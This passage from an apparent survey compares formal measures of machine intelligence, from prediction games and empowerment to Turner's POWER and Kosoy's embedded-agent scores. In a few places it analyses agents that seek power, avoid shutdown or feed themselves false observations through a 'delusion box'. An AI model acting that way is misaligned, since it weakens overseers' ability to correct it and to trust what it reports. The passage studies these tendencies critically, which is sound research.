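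The choice of hierarchy therefore has an effect similar to the choice of reference machine, but a more limited one. If one predictor learns every evader that another learns, it ranks at least as high on Hibbard's list and in both hierarchies. These scales can reverse the order of two predictors only if each learns some evader that the other doesn't.

Alexander and Hibbard show that no program can decide, for every pair of predictors, which has the higher original Hibbard score. For any program M, one can build a predictor that runs M for n steps before its guess in round n + 1. If M has stopped by then, the predictor plays a strong strategy, and otherwise it guesses 1. This predictor scores higher than one that always guesses 1 if and only if M eventually stops. A program that could compare every such pair would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

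To apply their measures beyond the game, Alexander and Hibbard imagine telling a generally intelligent machine to act as a predictor and then scoring its predictions. They don't claim that the score is the one true measure of its intelligence, since the machine might predict poorly but excel at other things, and they note that one could equally order it to play chess. They prefer prediction because it has close theoretical links to intelligence and because there is always a better predictor to aim for.

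### Doing what the precedents suggest

Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI), a theory developed in a series of forum posts, extends prediction from what will happen to what an agent ought to do. It defines intelligence as behaving in new situations the same way as in past examples of right action. The theory is modeled on common-law courts, which decide new cases by following precedent. Its argument for leaving out goals is that people don't seem to have a fixed final goal, and that programmers who try to write one down may get it wrong.

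Let A be a record of right actions and B a possible continuation. ACI sets

Pr(B is right, given A) = the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to B as the continuation of A.

Suppose every example in A shows a driver stopping at a red light, and the shortest program for "always stop" is 10 bits shorter than the shortest one that makes an exception today. If we ignore all other programs, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that stopping is right.

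A standard objection to treating brains as prediction machines is that if brains only tried to avoid surprises, people could sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens, until they starved. ACI's answer is that an agent predicts the right thing to do, not just its next sensation. The examples it predicts from include the evolutionary record of its ancestors, who left such places often enough to survive and reproduce.

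That answer depends on whose actions are in the record. If the record contains only the actions of survivors, survival determines which actions count as right. A trainer who picks the examples has the same influence. The formula takes the record A as given and provides no rule for choosing its examples.

ACI is not a measure either. Its formula scores continuations, and although ACI also claims that an agent's capability is its ability to predict, it gives no formula for ranking agents by that ability. Scoring an agent by how probable its actions are given A would penalise improvement. If A consists of games by club players who usually miss a certain kind of winning move, an agent that finds the move would score lower than one that misses it, because finding it is less probable given A. Removing the bad moves from A would help, but that requires a standard for good moves, such as winning.

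### Predicting and gaining from it

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, wants a definition that permits fair comparisons between people and AI systems. He borrows his method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a definition of a vague everyday concept can only be more or less satisfactory, not right or wrong. Carnap's four criteria are similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Chen points out that even if the time someone takes to run 100 metres met the last three criteria, we would reject it as a definition of intelligence because it has little to do with what people mean by the word.

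He compares six definitions: IQ tests, complex problem-solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. In his view, prediction explains a great deal and is practical to test, but it doesn't adequately explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. His Extended Predictive Hypothesis therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. He calls the second ability "gainability".

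The addition brings the definition closer to what people mean by intelligence, but it gives up the independence from goals that made prediction attractive. Whether a prediction benefits an agent depends on the agent's goals. A forecast of tomorrow's paperclip price is valuable to an agent trying to acquire paperclips but worthless to one whose goal is to avoid interference. To quantify gainability, an assessor would need either a utility function for each agent or a common unit such as money or energy.

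### A perfect predictor that never acts

Chen's addition responds to an old objection, made by Legg and Hutter, that tests of sequence prediction are passive because the subject only has to predict what comes next, never influence it. A system that predicted everything perfectly and did nothing else would get the maximum score.

A perfect predictor at the bottom of the playground slide, for example, could predict the consequences of every plan and still stay there. To climb, it also has to compare the plans by some standard and carry out the best one, as AIXI does.

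Given perfect forecasts, searching for a good plan is easy if computing time is unlimited. With realistic limits, finding a good plan among billions can be as hard as predicting the result of any one of them. A passive test also gives the subject its evidence, whereas an agent often has to act to get any, which is why a dogmatic prior can mislead AIXI.

Universal intelligence includes sequence prediction as one part of a larger test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe passive environments, in which actions affect the rewards but not the observations. They point out that a test made only of passive environments would measure sequence prediction and ignore planning. The Two Coins Game is a passive environment.

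The objection is weaker against Hibbard's game, where the evader reacts to the predictor's guesses. A predictor might even choose its early guesses to push the evader into a state where the evader is easy to predict. This is a form of planning, although its only purpose is to make later guesses correct.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. Prediction is easier to score because a good forecast doesn't depend on the forecaster's goals. Two forecasters who have the same evidence and reason equally well should give the same probability of rain, even if they want opposite things. Steering can't be scored without knowing the agent's goal, since agents with opposite goals should steer in different directions. Goertzel doubts more generally that either prediction or reward would characterise minds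 far above ours. Nobody can test this yet, but it is a reason to be cautious about calling any of these measures universal.

### The goal inside a forecast

Even a measure based purely on prediction needs a rule for scoring forecasts, and any such rule is a utility function on histories. The C-test, for example, scores an answer 1 if it is the expected letter and 0 otherwise.

The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster wins. Suppose Ann makes ten yes-or-no forecasts with 99.9 percent confidence and gets nine right, while Ben makes ten with 80 percent confidence and gets eight right. Ann wins if we count correct answers. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss for each forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Ann's average loss is 1 bit and Ben's is only 0.72, so Ben wins. Almost all of Ann's loss comes from her one confident mistake. Someone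 who bets on forecasts may care about that mistake much more than someone who only needs the most likely answer.

Hibbard's level is not an expected utility. Suppose we extended his definition to predictors that toss coins, and required them to learn every evader with certainty. A predictor that tossed a fair coin once to decide whether to behave like a level 3 or a level 7 predictor would have level 3, because it would be certain to succeed only up to that level. If the level were an expected utility, it would be 5, the average of the two. When Hibbard restates the game in terms of agents and environments, a correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Although his measure combines these results in an unusual way, every agent has the same goal, to match the evader's choice.

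Whoever designs the test also has to decide what the agent should predict and which answer counts as correct. A subject who sees a, d, g, j as the start of a repeating loop will answer "a" instead of "m". That answer, like continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58, is wrong only because the test's designer prefers a simpler rule. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* makes a similar point about number series in IQ tests, where the answer is unique only in that no other number earns points. The test manuals usually tell people to find the number that fits the pattern, and then use examples to explain what this means.

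The assessor has to choose what the agent predicts. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used the delusion box to feed itself a repetitive sequence, and any agent free to choose its own observations could raise its score the same way. The C-test prevents this by fixing the series in advance. Some facts are more worth predicting than others, however, and a plain count of predicted bits doesn't reflect the difference. It would rank a system that forecasts the flicker of every pixel on a screen above one that forecasts which patients will recover if the first predicted more bits, as it may well do.

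Prediction tests also work only if the agent is willing to give its best forecast. Alexander and Hibbard ensure this in their thought experiment by considering only machines that understand commands and try to obey them. The paperclip machine would answer a letter series correctly only if it expected more paperclips as a result. An assessor who could read the machine's internal model might be able to measure its predictive ability without its cooperation, but a test based on its answers would underrate it, as a test based on rewards does.

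## Measures based on how many outcomes an agent can reach

An assessor can count the outcomes an agent could bring about without the agent's cooperation and without knowing its goal. This approach has a basis in everyday preferences. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) observe in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and would rather be rich, healthy and free than poor, sick and imprisoned. People can state these preferences without knowing what they will want later.

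A very small world is enough to compare the measures. An agent begins at "start" and can move to "left" or "right", where it then stays forever.

### Actions as messages

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted to replace the utility functions that designers write and adjust for every system and task. Sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person, and each resource gives its owner more options. Similarly, Othello players noticed that the player with more available moves is better off on average.

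Counting actions is too crude, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat actions as messages that the agent sends through the world to its own sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the largest amount of information about the actions that the sensors could pick up:

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

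A is a sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading afterwards, and H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over all probability distributions over A.

If an agent at "start" picks a side by tossing a fair coin, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about where it will be, and knowing its action removes all of that uncertainty. Its empowerment is therefore 1 bit. At "left" every action has the same result, so its empowerment is 0. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Chance lowers it, so if one move in ten went to the wrong side, the empowerment at "start" would fall to about 0.53 bits.

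Taking the maximum matters when many actions have the same effect. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent chose uniformly at random, its sensors would receive only 0.08 bits of information about its actions. Its empowerment is 1 bit because it can choose the last action half the time.

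Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 10 by 10 cells in which an agent can move in four directions or stand still. Over five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most cramped cells, where the agent can reach 11 positions, to 5.52 bits in the most open, where it can reach 46. Cells with high empowerment tend to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, even though the calculation covers only five steps.

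### Counting paths

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, count paths instead of final states. They consider every path that a physical system might follow over a fixed period from its present state x, and take the entropy of the whole collection:

S(x) = −Σ q(path | x) × log₂ q(path | x),

where q is the probability of the path. A "causal entropic force" then pushes the system in the direction in which S rises fastest. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) explains the principle as one of maximum ignorance, under which all available paths are equally likely. "Start" then has two paths and an entropy of 1 bit, and "left" has one path and 0 bits.

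These values are the same as for empowerment, but the two measures differ if the world contains noise that the agent can't control. Suppose a coin at "left" flips automatically at every step. Over ten steps there are 1,024 equally likely paths, or 10 bits of path entropy, so an agent that sought path entropy would go to "left" and stay there. Empowerment is still 0 because the agent can't affect the coin.

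Wissner-Gross and Freer applied their force to four simulated systems. Two were a particle in a box and a pendulum hanging from a sliding pivot. Hewitt (2013) reports in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* that the pendulum stabilised upside down, a normally unstable position that leaves it a greater variety of future motions. *Causal Entropic Forces* describes the behaviour in the other two systems as tool use and social cooperation, although nobody had given these systems a goal.

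The science writer Philip Ball (2013) points out, however, that the researchers simply imposed this force on the particles, and that there is no real reason why the particles should obey it. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that natural selection might favour things that behave this way. The simulations show what a system would do if it sought a diversity of paths, but they aren't evidence that physics makes anything seek it.

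Kappen (2013) makes a more damaging argument in *Comment* that the force should have been zero. He models each step as a predictable movement plus a random kick. The predictable movement shifts the range of possible outcomes without widening it, so the entropy of a step depends only on the size of the kicks. If the kicks are equally large everywhere, as he says they are in the published examples, every starting point has the same path entropy, so no direction leads to more of it.

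Kappen argues that a particle loses no path entropy beside a wall, even though it has less room there, because the simulated collisions are elastic and each path that bounces is the mirror image of one that doesn't. This seems to depend on what is recorded about a path. Suppose a particle hops one cell left or right at random, and that beside the wall, a hop towards it bounces the particle into the same cell as a hop away. If only positions are recorded, the entropy is 1 bit per hop in the middle of the row and 0 bits beside the wall, which does produce a push towards the middle. Recording the direction of each hop as well would make the entropy 1 bit per hop in both places.

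Kappen accepts that variables missing from the record might explain the tool-use and cooperation examples, but not the pendulum or the particle in a box. He adds that path entropy isn't well defined in continuous time. One could measure it relative to some reference motion, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one. The behaviour in the simulations may therefore depend a good deal on details that the general principle doesn't specify.

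### What options are worth

Empowerment and path entropy both count useless options. Klyubin and colleagues accept this for an animal that lives in darkness but can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. The flash adds to its empowerment whether or not it is any use. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead value a state by how well an agent there could do on many different goals. They draw a reward function R at random from a chosen distribution, work out the best total the agent could achieve from state s, and average over the draws:

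POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the highest achievable discounted reward, and γ is the discount factor. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent doesn't control whether it starts in s. The factor in front turns the remaining sum into an average per step.

Suppose the rewards at "left" and "right" are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent already at "left" gets whatever reward is there, which is 1/2 on average. An agent at "start" can go to the better side. The probability that both rewards are below x is x², so the better one averages

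∫₀¹ (1 − x²) dx = 2/3.

With k end states instead of two, the average is k/(k + 1).

| End states within reach | Empowerment or path entropy (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.990 |

All three measures rank these states in the same order, but they rank some gambles differently. Suppose an agent can either have three options for certain or toss a coin for either one option or ten. The coin toss has a higher average empowerment (1.66 bits against 1.58) but a lower average POWER (0.70 against 0.75). Extra options soon stop adding much to POWER because the best of ten random rewards is already close to the maximum.

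POWER also depends on which goals the assessor considers likely. If every goal in the distribution gave a reward of 1 at "left" and nothing elsewhere, "left" would have the maximum POWER of 1 even though the agent has no options there.

Turner and colleagues deal with this by considering the different ways to shuffle the same rewards among the states. Suppose "left" is still a dead end, but "right" is now a junction with two end states beyond it. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three end states in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward is beyond the junction. More generally, if one state offers a copy of another's options and perhaps some extra ones, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second under at least half of the shuffles, whatever distribution the assessor started with.

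A similar theorem about behaviour shows that, in environments with suitable symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often includes not being shut down. Turner and colleagues caution that their theorems apply only to optimal policies in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, and don't prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power.

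A route with more POWER is also not always better. In one of their examples, one route leads to a place with a POWER of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three end states. Another leads to a place with a POWER of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of the three. The first route is better only if the third end state has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, it is a longer way to the same end state.

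### How finely and how far ahead

Empowerment and POWER can both change when the same world is described in more detail. If "left" is described as a shelf with eight places that the agent can choose among, the empowerment of "start" rises from 1 bit to log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If each place has its own independent reward, the POWER of "start" rises from 2/3 to 9/10.

Klyubin and colleagues avoid arbitrary descriptions by counting only differences that the agent's own sensors can detect. If turning a page with the left hand feels different from turning it with the right, these are two outcomes for the person reading but one for an observer who sees only the page. The count therefore depends on the design of the sensors. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a box in an open grid. If the agent can push the box and see it, empowerment is higher near the box, because the agent can end up in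 the same cell with the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is the same everywhere.

A designer can also choose the sensor deliberately. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses one that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. Selecting those parts comes close to choosing a goal. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that heat and sensor noise limit how finely outcomes can differ in a physical machine. This keeps the count finite, but it doesn't determine what the sensors should measure.

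The horizon, or how many steps ahead the agent looks, matters as much. Looking one step ahead, an agent locked in a room with a little space to move has the same empowerment as one in an open field. An agent looking 100 steps ahead in the maze can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every cell has an empowerment of 6.64 bits and the measure no longer favours any of them. A perfect memory has the same effect, because an agent that can sense everything it has ever done can tell every sequence of actions from every other. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because all-knowing, all-powerful beings have no reason to prefer one situation to another.

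Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary, and they give an example in which empowerment alternates between odd and even horizons and does not converge. Empowerment can also miss control over what happens along the way, because it compares only the final readings. They concede that counting whole trajectories could fix this. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) counts whole trajectories and lets each action respond to what has happened so far. POWER replaces the horizon with the discount factor γ, which also has to be chosen.

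### Good positions and good agents

Every agent at "start" has 1 bit of empowerment, whether it plans well or chooses its actions at random. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with "free will" that could perform any sequence of actions, and the maximum in their formula ranges over all of these sequences. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes the maximising policy as a way to score the state, not a prediction of what the person in it will do. The paperclip machine's arms could make staples, so staples count towards its empowerment even though it will never make any.

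Empowerment can therefore compare bodies and positions. A new limb, a better eye or a move out of a cramped corner may raise it. To compare policies, an assessor could average the empowerment of the states that each agent visits. But that average is the expected value of a function of the history, so it is another utility measure, and the goal it sets for every agent is to visit states from which it can reach many outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues likewise introduce empowerment as a universal utility function, and Salge and colleagues call it a pseudo-utility.

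A test of intelligence based on average empowerment can give the highest score to an agent that only waits. Suppose the agent in the example can also wait at "start", which raises the empowerment there to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Staying there forever then gives the highest average. An agent that wants something at "right" has to go there, and its empowerment drops to 0 when it succeeds. A capable agent must at some point give up options to get what it wants. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal state with low empowerment. Maximising empowerment works well for balancing a pole because an upright pole happens to be both what the designer wants and a position with many options.

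POWER in its original form assumes the best possible policy, so it credits everyone with the power to choose a winning lottery ticket, a weakness similar to empowerment's. Turner and colleagues describe a version that depends on the agent, which replaces the best possible policy with the one this agent would actually follow if it were given each reward function. In their example, one door leads to a junction with two end states and another leads to a junction with three, but two of those three each require one exact action out of more than anyone could ever try. With rewards drawn as before, an agent acting at random averages 1/2, one that has learned how to reach the three easy end states averages 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five averages 5/6.

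This version gives agents credit for using up options well, and agents that know more score higher. It now also measures success at announced goals, much like Goertzel's measure, so it needs a distribution over reward functions. The paperclip machine, which ignores the announced goal, averages 1/2, the same as an agent that acts at random.

### Things that are useful for almost any goal

One way to recognize the paperclip machine's intelligence is to look at what it must do before it can make many paperclips. It needs to survive and to get energy and materials, as a staple machine would. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such aims convergent instrumental goals, because achieving them helps with a wide range of final goals. An informal proposal published online defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve them. "Tends to" allows for bad luck, as averaging over environments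 does in universal intelligence.

This avoids some of the trouble with empowerment, because the agent doesn't have to hoard what it acquires. A machine that captured the energy of a star and then used it all on paperclips would still get credit for capturing it. However, the proposal is only a sketch, with no formula, and it doesn't specify how to weigh a unit of energy against a year of survival or a useful discovery. The natural way to set these weights is by how much each achievement helps with various goals, which requires a distribution over utility functions, as POWER does.

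One commenter objected that the definition fits only games with several turns. Resources are useful because the agent can use them later, but an agent can also show intelligence in a game that ends after one move, such as answering a mathematical question. The proposal's author replied that the important cases, such as inventing new technology, take many turns. That may be a good reason to study those cases, but the definition still doesn't measure intelligence in one-move games. Scoring answers by their accuracy would give a measure for those games, but an agent that gave wrong answers on purpose would get a low score however intelligent it was, which is the kind of mistake the proposal was meant to avoid.

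Some goals also make acquiring resources pointless. An agent that wants to die as quickly as possible would score close to zero, however ingeniously it overcame people's attempts to save it. The author accepts this result and treats dying quickly as an unintelligent goal. Very impatient agents would also score badly, because they take what they can get now instead of building up the means to get more. Intelligence can be defined this way, but the definition marks agents down for wanting something unusual, even though the proposal started from the idea that doing so is wrong.

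### Whether AIXI seeks empowerment

AIXI maximises expected reward, and its objective has no separate term for how many options it has. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that it still maximises a form of empowerment. If so, universal intelligence and measures that count options would favour the same agent.

Their argument goes through Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. They write ζ for its prediction of its own behaviour and π* for the optimal policy. To its usual objective they add a penalty for the divergence between the two, D(π* ‖ ζ), which is zero when they agree. They then derive an equation that, for a given situation, amounts to

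variational empowerment = empowerment − the sum of the divergences over the next k steps.

Researchers use variational empowerment as an approximation when they can't compute empowerment exactly. As Self-AIXI learns, its behaviour approaches the optimal policy and the divergence goes to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum, and that such an agent would seek power for its own sake as well as for the reward it brings.

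The conclusion doesn't follow from the equation. When the divergence reaches zero, variational empowerment equals ordinary empowerment in the agent's present situation, but the equation doesn't imply that the agent moves to a situation where empowerment is higher. In the example with waiting allowed, suppose "left" gives a reward of 1 at every step while "start" and "right" give none. An agent that knows this goes left at once. Its policy is optimal and the divergence is zero, but its empowerment has fallen permanently from 1.58 bits to 0.

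The penalty is also Hayashi and Takahashi's addition to Self-AIXI. They give it a weight λ and note that setting λ to 0 recovers the original Self-AIXI. Computing the penalty requires π*, the policy the agent is still trying to learn. They describe their results as primarily conceptual and report no experiments. They also assume that computing power is unlimited and that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

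They describe an agent choosing between a region with many possible actions and one with few, where the short-term reward is the same. An agent with an empowerment bonus prefers the region with more actions. AIXI would prefer that region only if it expected more reward there in the long run, as it often would while it was still unsure where the rewards were. In the example, if AIXI didn't yet know which side gave the reward and could find out by waiting a step, it could have good reason to wait, and it would go once it knew.

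## Measuring an agent that is part of the physical world

The measures described so far place the agent outside its environment. The two exchange signals, but the environment cannot change the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating the player. Real brains and computers, however, obey the same physics as everything around them.

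### What the separation hides

Suppose the robot that shelves plates runs on a computer beneath the shelf. Kosoy's *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* lists several problems with universal intelligence, three of which apply to this robot.

The efficiency problem is that the measure doesn't limit how much an agent can compute. People dispute whether thinking time should count, but a robot whose computer is part of its environment always uses time and energy to think.

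The duality problem, or "anvil problem", is that nothing in the modeled environment can damage or alter the agent. If the shelf falls on the computer, one of Legg and Hutter's environments can represent the accident by giving no further reward or by scrambling the robot's movements. It can't represent a blow that wipes half the robot's memory, because a policy receives the whole history at every step. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent that overlooks such changes may take great risks.

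The ontology problem is that the utility function is defined over the agent's actions and observations, while the robot's owner cares about plates. This gives the robot a reason to falsify its observations, as with the delusion box.

Kosoy also lists the degeneracy problem and a verifiability problem. On verifiability, she reasons that limited computing resources must be enough to measure intelligence, because natural selection produced it in humans. Universal intelligence does not meet this condition because it averages over programs that may run for extremely long times. Her argument seems too strict, though, because selection tested our ancestors only in the places where they lived, which is more like sampling a few environments than computing an average over all of them.

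### From an outside agent to a program that the world runs

Orseau and Ring remove the separation between agent and environment in steps. They begin with bounded optimality, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 1995. A program runs on a given machine for a fixed time in each cycle, such as 0.01 seconds, and the machine takes a default action if the program hasn't chosen one by then. Orseau and Ring combine this with Legg's measure and limit the program's computing steps per cycle and its memory. They also let the program output a replacement for itself along with each action. The resulting measure accounts for efficiency, but the environment still can't alter the program.

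In the next step, called space embedding, the program and its memory become part of the environment. In each cycle, the program proposes its own next version, and the environment returns the version that will run. The two are usually the same, but they may differ because an engineer has improved the code or a physical accident has damaged it.

An environment that can read an agent's code can base rewards on that code. For every agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives that agent 0 and every other agent 1, so no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run. Two programs that always choose the same actions can therefore get different scores, which could not happen under universal intelligence.

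A space-embedded program still runs on an unlimited computer outside the world. The last step, space-time embedding, has the environment do the computing as well. Separate actions and observations then disappear from the mathematics, leaving a sequence π_1, π_2, π_3 and so on, where π_1 is the program that someone puts into the world and each later π_t is what the world has turned it into. The value of a sequence so far is

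V(π_1…π_{t−1}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_1…π_{t−1}) × [γ_t × u(π_1…π_t) + V(π_1…π_t)],

with one term for every possible next state π_t. Here ρ gives the probability of each next state, u is a utility function with values between 0 and 1, and γ_t is the weight of step t. The best agent is the starting program with the highest V(π_1) among those of at most l bits. The formula needs no time limit, because the world determines how fast the program runs. It does need the limit on length, since the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write.

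Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The starting program is the initial pattern in a small square of cells, and part of that pattern is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its shape and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may crash into the heart.

Suppose the steps after the start have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A heart that survives each step with probability 1/2 has a value of 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3. If the rest of the pattern learns to deflect gliders and raises that probability to 0.9, the value is about 0.82. But a high value requires intelligence only if ρ makes survival difficult. If gliders never come, a heart made of four cells in a square has a value of 1, because the rules of the game leave such a block unchanged.

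The utility function also remains in the formula, although Orseau and Ring note that the best program need not represent it. They mention another utility function that counts the live cells on the grid. A pattern that endlessly emits gliders could score well on it without learning anything.

Kosoy finds the framework too general unless something constrains ρ. Wyeth and Hutter agree that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Orseau and Ring concede that we know far too little about ρ, which stands for our own universe, but their framework defines precisely what "the best program to put into this world" means. The ranking comes from ρ and u, and the assessor has to supply both.

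### A program as somebody's decision

V(π_1) is the utility to expect given that the world starts with program π_1. Kosoy noticed that "given that" can have several meanings, and that they correspond to rival theories of rational choice. She treats the program in a machine as a decision made by a programmer, or by natural selection in the case of DNA, and scores the program by how good that decision was. Three theories give three scores:

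- Evidential decision theory favours the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed.
- Causal decision theory favours the act with the best effects, treating the choice as an intervention that changes nothing in the past.
- Updateless decision theory favours the output that would be best for the deciding computation to have, judged by the initial probabilities and including its effects on anyone who predicts that computation.

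The evidential score is the average utility over the universes in which the machine contains program Q. For the causal score, Kosoy imagines a "divine intervention" that writes Q into the machine at time t, regardless of what happened before.

She illustrates the difference with another agent, Ω, which puts utility into two boxes before time t. Ω predicts whether the machine will take only the first box or both, and fills the boxes so that taking only the first is better. Suppose the second box always holds 0.1, and the first holds 0.8 if Ω predicted that the machine would leave the second box, and nothing otherwise.

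Evidence can mislead in another way. Suppose that half of all universes by weight are rich, with a baseline utility of 0.9, and half are poor, with a baseline of 0.1. A robot that works adds 0.05 in either. Programmers write an idle program 80 percent of the time in rich universes and 20 percent of the time in poor ones.

| Score | Takes the first box | Takes both boxes | Idle program | Working program |
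|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Causal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Updateless | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The causal scores for the boxes assume that the first box is full with probability 1/2. The intervention can't change this probability, whatever its value, so the program that takes both boxes always scores 0.1 more, even though Ω leaves such programs with almost nothing. The evidential score ranks the programs correctly in the box problem, but it ranks the idle program higher in the other problem because idleness is a sign of a rich universe. A measure of intelligence shouldn't credit a program with its programmers' wealth. Only the updateless score avoids both mistakes.

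The updateless score was hard to state exactly. In 2013 Kosoy compared two predictions of utility made under the same time limit, only one of which was made knowing which program the machine contains. If the limit is very short, the predictor has no time to use this information, and if it is very long, the predictor can work out the program anyway. She therefore looked at the limit for which the information helps most. This gave her a condition for a maximally intelligent program, but she didn't think it made sense to compare the quantity between different programs.

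In a sequel from 2014, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, she called that attempt unsatisfactory and proposed

I(Q) = Σ w(H) × E[U | the machine in H contains Q],

with one term for each hypothesis H about how the universe works. The weights w(H) come from a revised quasi-Solomonoff prior and don't depend on Q, so an idle program gets no credit for being common in rich universes.

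The expectation is difficult to define because a deterministic H already settles which program the machine contains, so the condition is false for every other program. Kosoy solves this by limiting how far the assessor reasons. At first, the assessor gives every mathematical statement a probability of 1/2. At depth D, it excludes every combination of true and false statements that leads to a contradiction within a proof of length D. Eventually this shows that the machine doesn't contain Q, so Kosoy uses the greatest depth at which the machine might still contain it. With the two boxes, a short proof shows that if the program takes only one, Ω predicted this and filled it, whereas finding out which program the universe really produces takes a much longer proof.

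One commenter asked whether stopping just short of the answer has good properties in general. Kosoy replied that it gives the right values in simple examples, which is encouraging but leaves the question open.

### What Kosoy's scores leave unsolved

Kosoy recommends reading the 2014 score as the value of an answer to "what should I program into my robot?" The score then reflects the delays and side effects of thinking, because the machine has to carry it out physically. The utility function can refer to anything in the starting model of the universe, including physical objects such as plates, so the ontology problem becomes a matter of choosing a good model. That model has to allow for the machine's destruction, or the agent's preferences may stop making sense when it discovers that it can be destroyed.

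If a detailed model describes the agent as a brain, particle by particle, and the agent learns that it is really a coarser simulation, the agent loses its grounds for trusting its own reasoning. Kosoy soon moved to utility functions defined over every possible universe, which avoids this problem but makes the functions hard to write.

She reported in 2013 that her proposal solved neither the degeneracy problem nor the verifiability problem. She also had no proof that maximally intelligent programs, as she defined them, exist, and no settled way to score other programs. The sequel assigns a number to every program but gives no simple description of the best one. It also leaves a problem of self-trust. A formal system can't prove its own soundness, so an agent may be unable to rely fully on the logic it reasons with.

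The sequel offers a version without a fixed utility function. The assessor attaches a storage device to the machine and leaves its contents unspecified. The formula the device holds at the start serves as the utility function, and the weights of the hypotheses determine how much each formula counts. Kosoy describes the result as a sort of general-purpose intelligence. Storing a formula resembles announcing a goal, as in Goertzel's measure, and this version underrates the paperclip machine for the same reason.

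### Agents that predict themselves

Wyeth and Hutter test the most direct way of placing AIXI inside the world it models. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs and judges hypotheses only by its observations and rewards. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff induction to the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, as if one program had generated all of it. A hypothesis therefore gains weight if it predicted the agent's own actions well, which amounts to a form of evidential decision theory.

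An assessor could also use this idea to measure intelligence, by taking a policy's value in the joint mixture instead of in the blended environment ξ. Joint AIXI would then have the highest score by definition. Whether that score is trustworthy depends on how well the mixture predicts.

Wyeth and Hutter find that the joint mixture can fail even in a very simple world, where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and the world sends the same digit back. Some sequences of actions drive the probability that the mixture assigns to the world's responses towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture never assigns those responses a probability below the initial weight of the copying environment. If that environment's program is 10 bits long, the probability never falls below about 1/1,024, however long the exchange continues.

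The sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable, and the proof assumes that an adversary picks them. Joint AIXI may never choose such actions itself, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in practice. Rescaling the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1 lets the mixture learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Whether this also works for stochastic environments is an open question.

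The problem arises because AIXI is harder to compute than any hypothesis it considers, so no hypothesis describes AIXI itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already found a way around this with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle, and it answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An agent with access to one can include itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but they call its need for unlimited computation a serious limitation, so Kosoy's efficiency problem remains.

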